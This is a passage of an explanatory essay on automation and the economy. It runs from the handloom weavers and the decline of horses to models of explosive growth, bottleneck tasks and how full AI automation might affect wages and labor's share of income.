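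| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 220,000 | no figure |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | no figure |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | no figure |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. Adjusted for prices, it fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while the number of weavers grew by almost a third. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept arriving. Leaving was harder because factories had too few places and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less, and many weavers hated the idea of working to someone else's schedule. Workers could not legally bargain together over pay, but mill owners had an understanding not to hire people who had quit another local mill.

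Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse, but it probably explains only part of the fall before 1820. Britain had 14,150 power looms that year, and the earliest ones had been barely faster than a hand loom. If each did the work of three weavers, together they replaced about 42,000 people in a trade of 240,000. Overcrowding in the trade and the bad years after the Napoleonic Wars probably caused much of the early decline. The power loom's role is much clearer after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

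The cotton industry as a whole had more workers in 1862 than in 1820, and by 1862 nearly all of them were in factories. But factory pay hardly rose in real terms between 1820 and 1850, and a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been seventy-four by then.

Something similar could happen with AI that automates only part of a job. Pay could rise for the tasks that still need people, and more people would train for them. Once AI could do those tasks too, these people would be worse off than if they had never trained.

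### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that he had been wrong and that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers."

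Ricardo gave the example of a businessman who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers for a year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, of which he keeps £2,000 as profit and uses the rest to pay them the next year. Then one year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods. He takes his usual £2,000 and has only £5,500 left for wages. If the machine lets him go on earning £2,000 a year, he has lost nothing, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

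Ricardo did not want the government to discourage machinery, because he thought investors would take their money abroad. He also expected higher profits to lead to more saving and, in time, more demand for labor. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, restates Ricardo's conclusion about machinery in modern terms as "capital-biased technological change," which raises demand for capital and lowers it for workers. If this effect is strong enough, wages can fall while national income grows.

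When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, average output per worker rises, but the output added by one more worker can fall. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that pay depends on this second quantity, the marginal product, so wages can fall even as output per worker grows. Wages can still rise if cheaper goods create enough demand for the work machines cannot do, as cheap yarn did for weavers, or if new kinds of work appear. Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work became widespread only after about 1850, with railways and modern engineering.

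They also think that the weavers' distress helped to change Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, but he entered Parliament in 1819, when protests by weavers were at their height. This is plausible, though nobody has found a moment when he changed his mind. In an 1821 letter, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labor. His published example is less extreme, and economists still disagree about whether it describes the Britain of his time.

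### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory towns in 1845, and Allen named the long delay in wage growth after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. In his model, better technology acts like additional workers, so the country needs more machines, buildings and houses. Machines and workers were poor substitutes at the time, with an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.2, so the owners of scarce capital could earn high profits. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over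 40, while labor's fell from about 60 percent to about 50.

The same profits eventually ended the pause in wage growth. Workers had almost nothing to save, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s, and by the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital to go with the new technology. Wages then grew along with output.

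Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the slow growth of wages instead to rapid population growth on limited land, which could hold pay down without capitalists taking a larger share. Population growth also matters in Allen's model. When he removed it, the pause in wage growth disappeared because the country had fewer new workers to equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. The two sides still disagree about whether the extra workers were mainly short of capital or of land.

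The two sides also partly explain different decades. Bouscasse and colleagues focus mainly on the late eighteenth century, and the builders' wages they use rise sharply after 1800. In Allen's data, wages grew faster than output per worker between 1760 and 1800 and then did not grow at all until 1830. Much of the difference depends on the price of bread and how much of it people ate. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 percent using Gregory Clark's price index but by 25 percent using Allen's. Clark at first gave bread and flour a small weight, partly because of a political pamphlet from 1734, and later raised it. Allen says that even Clark's prices show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

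Allen's account seems stronger for the decades after 1800. If land had been the main shortage, landowners should have gained what workers lost, but landowners' share of income was falling. Bouscasse and colleagues would reply that production was coming to need less land, which would have held rents down. They also do not use figures for national output, so their method cannot show directly who received it. But Allen calculates profits as whatever is left of total output after wages and rent, so a mistake in any of those figures ends up in profits. The business records of cotton and woolen firms do show returns close to his estimates.

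*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) offers a third explanation, in which labor's share changed little. Crafts found that wages measured against the price of what workers made grew about as fast as output per worker, while wages measured against the price of what workers bought grew more slowly. For example, if a spinner makes twice as much yarn and the price of yarn halves, an hour of spinning is worth the same amount of money, so the mill can afford the same wage. If the price of bread hasn't changed, the spinner is no better off, even though nobody is taking a larger share.

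These explanations have different implications for AI. In Allen's model, wages caught up because machines needed workers to run them, so workers became scarce once machines were plentiful. AI that could easily replace workers would not make them scarce, and more investment would not end the pause in wage growth.

If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, the closest equivalent to a growing population might be a growing number of AI systems, which companies can copy much faster than a human population can grow. Owners of whatever stayed scarce, perhaps land or energy, would then gain as landowners once did. If Crafts is right, people's gains would depend on what AI makes cheaper, and nearly free software and legal advice would not help them much with rent.

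### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that workers might go the way of farm horses. Like the weavers, horses were in greater demand after the first machines arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to a peak of about 26 million in the late 1910s. Railways carried far more goods than wagons had, and horses had to haul those goods to and from the stations. Steam engines were too heavy and clumsy to replace horses in most farm fields and city streets, but trucks and gasoline tractors could, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained.

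It pays to keep a horse if its work is worth more than its feed, stable and care. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two horses and a driver can plow two acres a day. The driver costs $3 a day and the horses' upkeep costs $2, so plowing costs $2.50 an acre. If a tractor can then plow for $1.50 an acre, including fuel and a driver, plowing two acres with horses is worth only $3. The driver's pay uses all of that, leaving nothing for the horses' upkeep.

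When the number of workers fell in a Malthusian economy, the pay of those who remained rose. But a fall in the number of horses did not make the remaining ones more valuable, because farmers could plow with tractors instead. The cost of keeping horses also did not fall enough to save them, so farmers stopped breeding replacements. Tractors made feed cheaper to grow, but the roughly 90 million acres of American cropland that had fed horses and mules could now grow crops to sell. Drivers and stable hands were also becoming more expensive as human wages rose.

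AI could reduce the cost of what people need by more than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse. A low wage might then still buy a decent living, so a person's pay need not fall below subsistence just because AI can do the job more cheaply. The horse comparison also leaves out at least three things that people have and horses did not.

When tractors replaced horses, the savings went to farmers and their customers. People, unlike horses, can own property, so a person with enough shares could live well without a wage. Many people own little, though, and for them this difference would matter only if governments or companies gave them a share of the new wealth.

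People could also vote to tax the owners of machines. Most weavers in 1820 could not vote, and their petitions to Parliament did not save their trade. Voters today have a much better chance of getting help, as long as elections still decide who governs.

The third difference, that people are customers, is the weakest of the three protections. Horses bought nothing, so nobody lost sales when they disappeared, whereas businesses that replaced all their workers would seem to lose their customers. But a single company saves the whole wage when it replaces a worker and loses only a tiny part of that worker's spending. If most income went to the owners of machines, businesses could sell to those owners instead, or sell more machines to one another. Being customers would protect people only if they had an income from something other than work.

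## What happens to growth if machines can do all the work?

Steam engines let British producers use coal and machines in place of land, and AI might let producers use machines in place of people. Since land stopped being the main limit on growth, the supply of workers has limited it, because extra output no longer leads to extra workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. If machines could run, build and improve one another, investment could increase almost every input, and the remaining limits would be land, energy and time.

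### Machines that build machines

Under full automation, the simplest formula for output is

Y = A·K

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers and robots that do what workers used to do, and A is the output that one unit of machinery produces in a year. People invest a fraction s of output in new machines, and a fraction δ of the existing machines wears out each year. The stock therefore grows each year by

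s·A·K − δ·K

and dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − δ. Output is proportional to the number of machines, so it grows at the same rate. With A = 0.3, s = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the economy grows by 4 percent a year. If people invest 60 percent of output instead, it grows by 13 percent. Growth does not slow down, because the millionth machine adds as much as the first.

When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In Hansen and Prescott's factory, doubling the machines raises output by only 32 percent but doubles wear and tear. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. The table shows output relative to its starting level in two economies that both begin with 0.3 units of output per unit of machinery and never get new technology.

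| Years | Full automation, 30% invested | Full automation, 60% invested | Fixed workers, 30% invested | Fixed workers, 60% invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 21 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 451 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.5 | 2.3 |

With a fixed number of workers, investing more lets output reach a higher level, but output still eventually stops growing. Modern economies have kept growing because new technology makes each worker more productive.

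A value of 0.3 for A is not far from what capital produces today. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, which means each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year. But people work with today's capital. A fully automated economy would have to use some of its capital to do their work, so A could be lower.

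A, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, could also rise. If better designs doubled it to 0.6, growth would go from 4 percent to at least 13 percent without any extra saving, and if designs kept improving, growth would keep speeding up. With 30 percent of output invested, growth of 30 percent a year would need an A of about 1.2, meaning a machine earns back its cost in about ten months.

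Hansen and Prescott's factories appeared once they became profitable, and Trammell and Korinek describe something similar for robots. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, and eventually it is cheaper to build a robot than to hire a person, even if robots have not improved. In their model this happens once capital per worker exceeds

R·α/(1−α)

where R is the cost of a machine that can do all of one worker's work and α is the exponent on other equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If α is 0.3, a complete substitute for a worker would be worth building at any price below about $990,000. The real limit would be lower, because the model ignores running costs and assumes that robots last as long as other capital. Still, the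 calculation suggests that full automation depends more on what machines can do than on what they cost.

### More people, more ideas

World output seems to have grown faster and faster for most of history. In the figures Davidson uses, its growth rate first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

Many economists explain this by the way ideas spread. Any number of workshops can use the same loom design at once, though each needs its own loom. An economy with twice as many workers and machines can therefore make twice as much with the designs it already has. If the larger population also comes up with better designs, output more than doubles. In a Malthusian economy, the extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again.

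The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model in 1993. He assumed that population keeps pace with technology, and that twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Each doubling of the population then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, and after 2,000 years the formula gives an infinite population. Something has to change before then, but the formula describes how growth could be almost invisible for thousands of years and then become rapid without any change in how people behave.

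Kremer's best-known evidence comes from five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. According to Davidson, the order of their technology levels in 1500 CE exactly matched the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. The odds of an exact match by chance are 1 in 120. But with so few regions, other explanations are hard to rule out. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which could have given it an early start in farming regardless of its population.

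The long record of accelerating growth is also less reliable than it looks. Estimates of ancient output are based on estimates of ancient population, so Guinnane's doubts about the population figures apply to output too. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of this kind to the record back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicts. That suggests a separate jump, perhaps like the one in Hansen and Prescott's model. Davidson concludes that the feedback from ideas probably played an important part, alongside structural changes that the feedback does not explain.

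The feedback ended when births began to fall in rich countries around 1880. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth stopped accelerating. Ideas have also become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Because population growth is slowing, Davidson expects economic growth to slow too, unless something other than people can do the research.

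He argues that AI could do it. If AI systems can do all the work that people do, including research, extra output can pay for more AI workers, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The total supply of labor would once more grow with output, as it did before 1880, and could grow much faster than a human population. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

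A skeptic could reply that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, and that falling births had little to do with it. Davidson tested this with several growth models, in which growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas just as hard to find. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the same family of models that the skeptic doubts.

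In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He combined a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. The first estimate would probably be higher today because he made it before the current generation of AI models. The second depends more on economics than on AI, and economists still disagree about it.

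### From more workers to explosive growth

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than three years. China's economy, the best-known case of rapid growth, grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that such growth would not need any new ideas once AI could do people's work. They estimate that hardware matching the computing power of one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, the number of AI workers in their model could grow by 30 percent a year if the economy invested about 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But hardware prices were halving about every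 two and a half years when they wrote, and at that pace a fall in prices would offset the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out robot bodies, which would add to the cost of physical work.

New ideas make explosive growth easier to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu infer from Bloom's estimates that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. If the exponent on everything else that people can accumulate is more than 0.68, the two add up to more than 1. Doubling all the inputs then more than doubles output, which is enough to supply more than twice the inputs, so growth speeds up by itself.

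A fixed amount of land lowers the exponent on machines, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5 percent, which would make the exponent on machines about 0.95 under full automation. Machines and output then grow as population did in the Malthusian economy, at the rate of technical progress divided by the exponent on land. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land's exponent is 0.05, output grows by 20 percent a year. If labor is the input that investment cannot increase, with a share of two thirds, the same formula gives 1.5 percent.

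AI might automate research before it automates most production, and Trammell and Korinek find that the effect on growth would then be much less certain. On Bloom's average estimates, automating only research would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third to a half of the population growth rate. But returns to research differ greatly between industries. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, and software efficiency has also grown faster than the number of people working on it. If AI research resembled these fields more than the average, growth could explode even while ordinary production still needed people. Growth could also speed up temporarily, long enough to bring full automation closer.

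### Tasks that only people can do

The models so far assume that machines can do everything. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that the sectors with the fastest productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that people now spend little of their income on farm products, while services that improve slowly take a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and argue that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve."

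Suppose that half of all tasks go into X₁ and half into X₂, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half. Output is then

Y = 1 / (½·1/X₁ + ½·1/X₂)

If X₁ and X₂ are both 1, output is 1. If AI can do the first half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, X₁ becomes infinite, its term disappears, and output rises to 1/(½), or 2. Output only doubles because production still needs the other half of the tasks.

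The calculation assumes that the other half gets no extra inputs. If all the people and machines that did the first half move to the second, X₂ doubles and output quadruples. The table shows how much output is multiplied in each case, including for an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

| Tasks AI makes free | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, everybody moves | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, everybody moves |
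|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Jones and Tonetti's most striking examples use the "nobody moves" assumption. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and they calculate that if AI did all of it for free, output would rise by about 2 percent or less at elasticities up to one half. Free cognitive work of every kind, which accounts for about a third of output, would raise output by less than 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. By the same formula, output would rise by nearly 80 percent if all the labor and capital released from cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks.

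Erdil and Besiroglu assume that inputs can move between tasks, which is how they reach a hundredfold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks. Their assumption seems better for the long run, since people can eventually retrain, and Jones and Tonetti's seems better for the first years, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician. Neither assumption accounts for the cost of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI increased the input into each task only ninefold, output could rise no more than tenfold even with full automation.

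### How quickly the last tasks go

Whether partial automation produces explosive growth also depends on how fast AI reaches the remaining tasks. Suppose that, in the version with an elasticity of one half in which everybody moves, AI automates 1 percent of the original tasks each year. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent when half the tasks remain, and by 23 percent when a tenth remain. In the year when the share remaining falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, output quadruples. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a pattern like this because each task becomes more valuable to automate as fewer remain.

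Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1 percent, growth stays at about 2 percent forever. In their simulation, workers still earn about two thirds of income when machines do nearly all the tasks. This fits the twentieth century well, when automation continued but growth and labor's share of income changed little.

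Which of these assumptions fits the future depends on whether the last tasks will be much harder to automate than the earlier ones. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Customers may also want a person for some work even if a machine can do it. But the fewer tasks remain, the more money there is in automating them, and AI could help with the research.

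To measure how automation has affected growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. From its answers, they estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after that year. But these estimates are sensitive to ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap in improvement rates falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

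They then used these estimates to simulate the future. When AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. Whether the last 3 percent of tasks can be automated makes no visible difference in this simulation for 75 years. When every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth reaches almost 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions are right.

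Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI systems have begun to make such choices, so this weak link may not last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, sides with the optimists. It cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 as Jones's fastest case and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because automation would come sooner than he allows.

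In some models, growth can explode despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent work by Davidson and colleagues in which this happens while some tasks still need people, provided that automation advances fast enough. The weak-link models do show that very capable AI need not bring fast growth soon, so slow growth today is little evidence of what would happen after the last few essential tasks were automated.

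### When returns are slightly less than constant

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond objects to the formula Y = A·K because its exponent on machines is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly below 1, growth from accumulation alone eventually stops, and if it is slightly above, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge assumption, because a tiny change in the exponent completely changes the outcome, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

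The objection is correct, but it matters less over decades than over millennia. Suppose the exponent on machines is 0.95 instead of 1, as it would be if land took 5 percent of income, and the other numbers from the first example stay the same. With 30 percent of output invested and no new technology, output stops growing only after it has risen about 70,000-fold, compared with 48 percent when the exponent was 0.4. Growth would slow long before then, from 4 percent to about 2 percent by the time the stock of machines had grown a hundredfold. New ideas would speed it up again.

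Hammond doubts that ideas would come fast enough. He expects the returns to research to keep falling, and he thinks that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets better at making pizza will eventually have customers who want hamburgers, and what it has learned may not help it make them. He also argues that production could not run far ahead of consumption, because somebody has to want the output. He forecasts that AI will bring a temporary burst of faster growth that never holds at 30 percent a year.

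His doubt about research is stronger than his argument about demand. Owners of machines can keep investing as long as new machines are profitable, even if people don't consume more. But the returns to research could well fall. Estimates of those returns come from human researchers in a slowly growing economy, so applying them to growth ten times as fast is a guess, whether one predicts that returns will fall or hold up. Aghion and colleagues make a related point by comparing AI to a fisherman who might be better at fishing, but "it would not change what is in the pond."

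### Energy, land and time

Physical limits would eventually stop growth in any of these economies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the figure at more than five thousand. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so output could grow perhaps a hundredfold before land runs out, even if nobody learns to use it more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years, so these limits would allow explosive growth to begin but might end it within a generation.

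Land and energy could also start to hold back growth long before they run out. Their share of income is small today, but if machines are poor substitutes for natural resources, resources will increasingly limit output as machines accumulate, and their share will rise, as land's would have in Britain without coal. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, growth first speeds up, then eventually slows to the rate at which people or machines find ways to do more with the same resources.

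Some processes take time however much money and intelligence goes into them. Builders have to wait for concrete to set, and researchers have to follow patients through a drug trial. Erdil and Besiroglu find that such delays would prevent explosive growth only if they kept the stock of machines and buildings from growing by about 30 percent a year. That is twice the 15 percent that China's economy reached at its peak. They think AI could help close the gap, but they concede growth might speed up for a while and stall before reaching 30 percent. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

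Governments could also slow growth on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would work for long, citing Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans once they were obviously futile. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from using the machines, and a government that restricted AI at home would have more control over the result.

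If rules required people to approve certain decisions, for example, those decisions would remain a bottleneck however capable AI became. Suppose such rules reserved a quarter of all tasks for people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was one third. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, automating everything else would raise output at most eightfold. Over thirty years, that would be growth of about 7 percent a year, more than three times the usual rate in rich countries.

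## What happens to wages if machines can do all the work?

Wages could rise or fall even if the economy grew fast. Full automation could move a worker's wage, labor's share of national income and a household's total income in different directions. The average wage equals labor's share times output per worker. If output per worker grows 20-fold while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, wages double. If the share falls to 1.5 percent, wages halve. Households also get income from property and the government, so they could become richer while their wages fell.

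*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives separate thresholds for the wage and labor's share of income. Adding AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1, but it raises the wage if the elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the exponent on ordinary capital. If α is a third, adding AI raises pay and lowers labor's share at any elasticity between 1 and 3. Economists mostly agree that full automation would shrink labor's share, so the dispute is mainly about the wage.

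### Pay set by the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough compute (the hardware and running time that AI systems use), and that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. Some work may take a great deal of compute. Restrepo doubts that even therapy requires a human, because an AI system that was always available and knew its patient perfectly might make up for not being human.

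Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and he thinks his own job as an academic economist may be too.

Suppose AI produced all the energy and people grew all the food. As compute grew, energy output would rise but food output would not, and food would become so expensive that it would be worth using compute to farm. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so AI eventually does at least part of the work at each one. People may keep working alongside it, but growth no longer depends on them.

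At that point a worker and the compute that could replace him are interchangeable. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A·(Q + H)

Each unit of compute produces output A, so total output grows with the stock of compute. A worker whom one unit could replace also adds A to output, so the worker is paid A. That pay does not fall to zero, because replacing the worker would use compute that is valuable elsewhere, but it does not rise as the economy grows either.

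In the table, 100 workers can each do the work of one unit of compute, and A is 1.

| Compute | Output | Pay per worker | Labor share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

The last column is the reason for Restrepo's title. Supplementary work does not change the result much, because if a hotel receptionist's pay rose above the cost of the compute that could do her job, the hotel would buy the compute.

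A rough calculation shows how quickly this might happen. Restrepo's sources put the human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers in 2023 at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as those computers. If compute doubled every ten months, as Nvidia's chips have recently done, it would catch up with the brains between about 2034 and 2042. If AI could do all work by then, labor's share in this model would be 50 percent. But the growth of compute could easily slow, and AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain for the same work.

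Restrepo also argues that full automation cannot make workers as a group worse off. A few of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive market, their pay outside the zone must be at least as high, or they would gain by moving in. He admits this argument fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Even then, he notes, wages and land rents together would rise. That would help workers only if they owned land.

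Individual workers could lose in any case. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, businesses automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and businesses are waiting for better software, each breakthrough replaces people immediately. Workers whose skills are the last to be automated earn a premium until the breakthrough comes, and then their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

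### The point where labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculate how wages might change on the way to full automation. Production in their model consists of many small tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a fraction that rises over time. As the fraction rises, the existing machines have to cover more tasks, and workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Labor stops being scarce once the fraction reaches

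K/(K + L)

where K is the stock of machines, measured by the number of workers they could replace, and L is the number of workers. With ten times as much machinery as labor, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91 percent. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formula for that case, with an elasticity of 0.2. Output and the wage are both 1 when machines can do nothing.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
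|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83 percent of the tasks. Over the next eight percentage points, wages fall back to where they started, while output keeps growing. If the economy works like this, rising wages during automation are weak evidence that wages will stay high.

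More machinery delays the collapse. With a hundred times as much machinery as labor, wages don't collapse until 99 percent of tasks are automated. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate several speeds of automation. If businesses automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output growth reaches 18 percent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but some remain out of reach. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

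A government could also keep wages growing by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, the restrictions that maximize wage growth begin to limit automation in the fourteenth year. They reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually they eliminate almost all the output the economy could have had.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell accepts that wages could stagnate after full automation but objects to Korinek and Suh's calculation of how low they would be. Korinek and Suh fitted a formula to today's economy, then raised the elasticity of substitution while holding the formula's other parameter constant. Trammell points out that it would be just as reasonable to hold a different combination of the parameters constant, and that the choice of combination could produce any answer. He reports that Korinek agrees. The model therefore gives a reason why wages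 might rise and then fall, but it cannot show how far they would fall.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that wages could fall below subsistence level. He put the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. AI would add an enormous number of workers to the economy, and each extra worker would add less output if land and other inputs did not keep up. Better technology could raise wages again, but Barnett expects improvements to run out eventually. He still thinks people might live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity.

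His argument is close to Malthus's. In the Malthusian example with 100 acres and 100 workers, the wage was 0.5. If 9,900 AI workers joined them, the wage would fall to 0.05, and only a tenfold improvement in technology could restore it.

Trammell thinks this result requires two conditions. AI has to be a nearly perfect substitute for people, and something the economy needs has to stay scarce as the number of AI workers grows. Without the second condition, adding robots is like adding immigrants. If a country doubles its population with immigrants who have the same skills as the natives, and investors double its capital, wages stay the same. If the immigrants' skills are slightly different, natives as a group gain. A commenter who appears to be Barnett replied that he had set out almost exactly the same conditions and thought them more likely than Trammell did.

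Land and other natural resources seem most likely to stay scarce, and they receive less than 5 percent of income today. Suppose their share is 5 percent, and AI raises the number of workers and the equipment they use a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is 1, wages fall by 21 percent. If it is 0.5, they fall by 97 percent. Today's small resource share is compatible with either outcome. Trammell considers the effect of natural resources weak as long as the economy stays fairly close to its present state, but a hundredfold increase would take it far from that state. Technology that made better use of land or energy could offset some or all of the loss.

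Some people reply to Barnett that AI would make goods so cheap that even a low wage would buy a good life. This is true of goods that need little besides AI, but food and housing also need land. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 70 on manufactured goods and services and 30 on food and housing. If AI cuts its pay to 20 and the price of the manufactured goods and services by 99 percent, they cost only 0.7, and the household has 19.3 left for food and housing that used to cost 30. Data centers and solar farms could also bid up the price of land, which would make food and housing more expensive.

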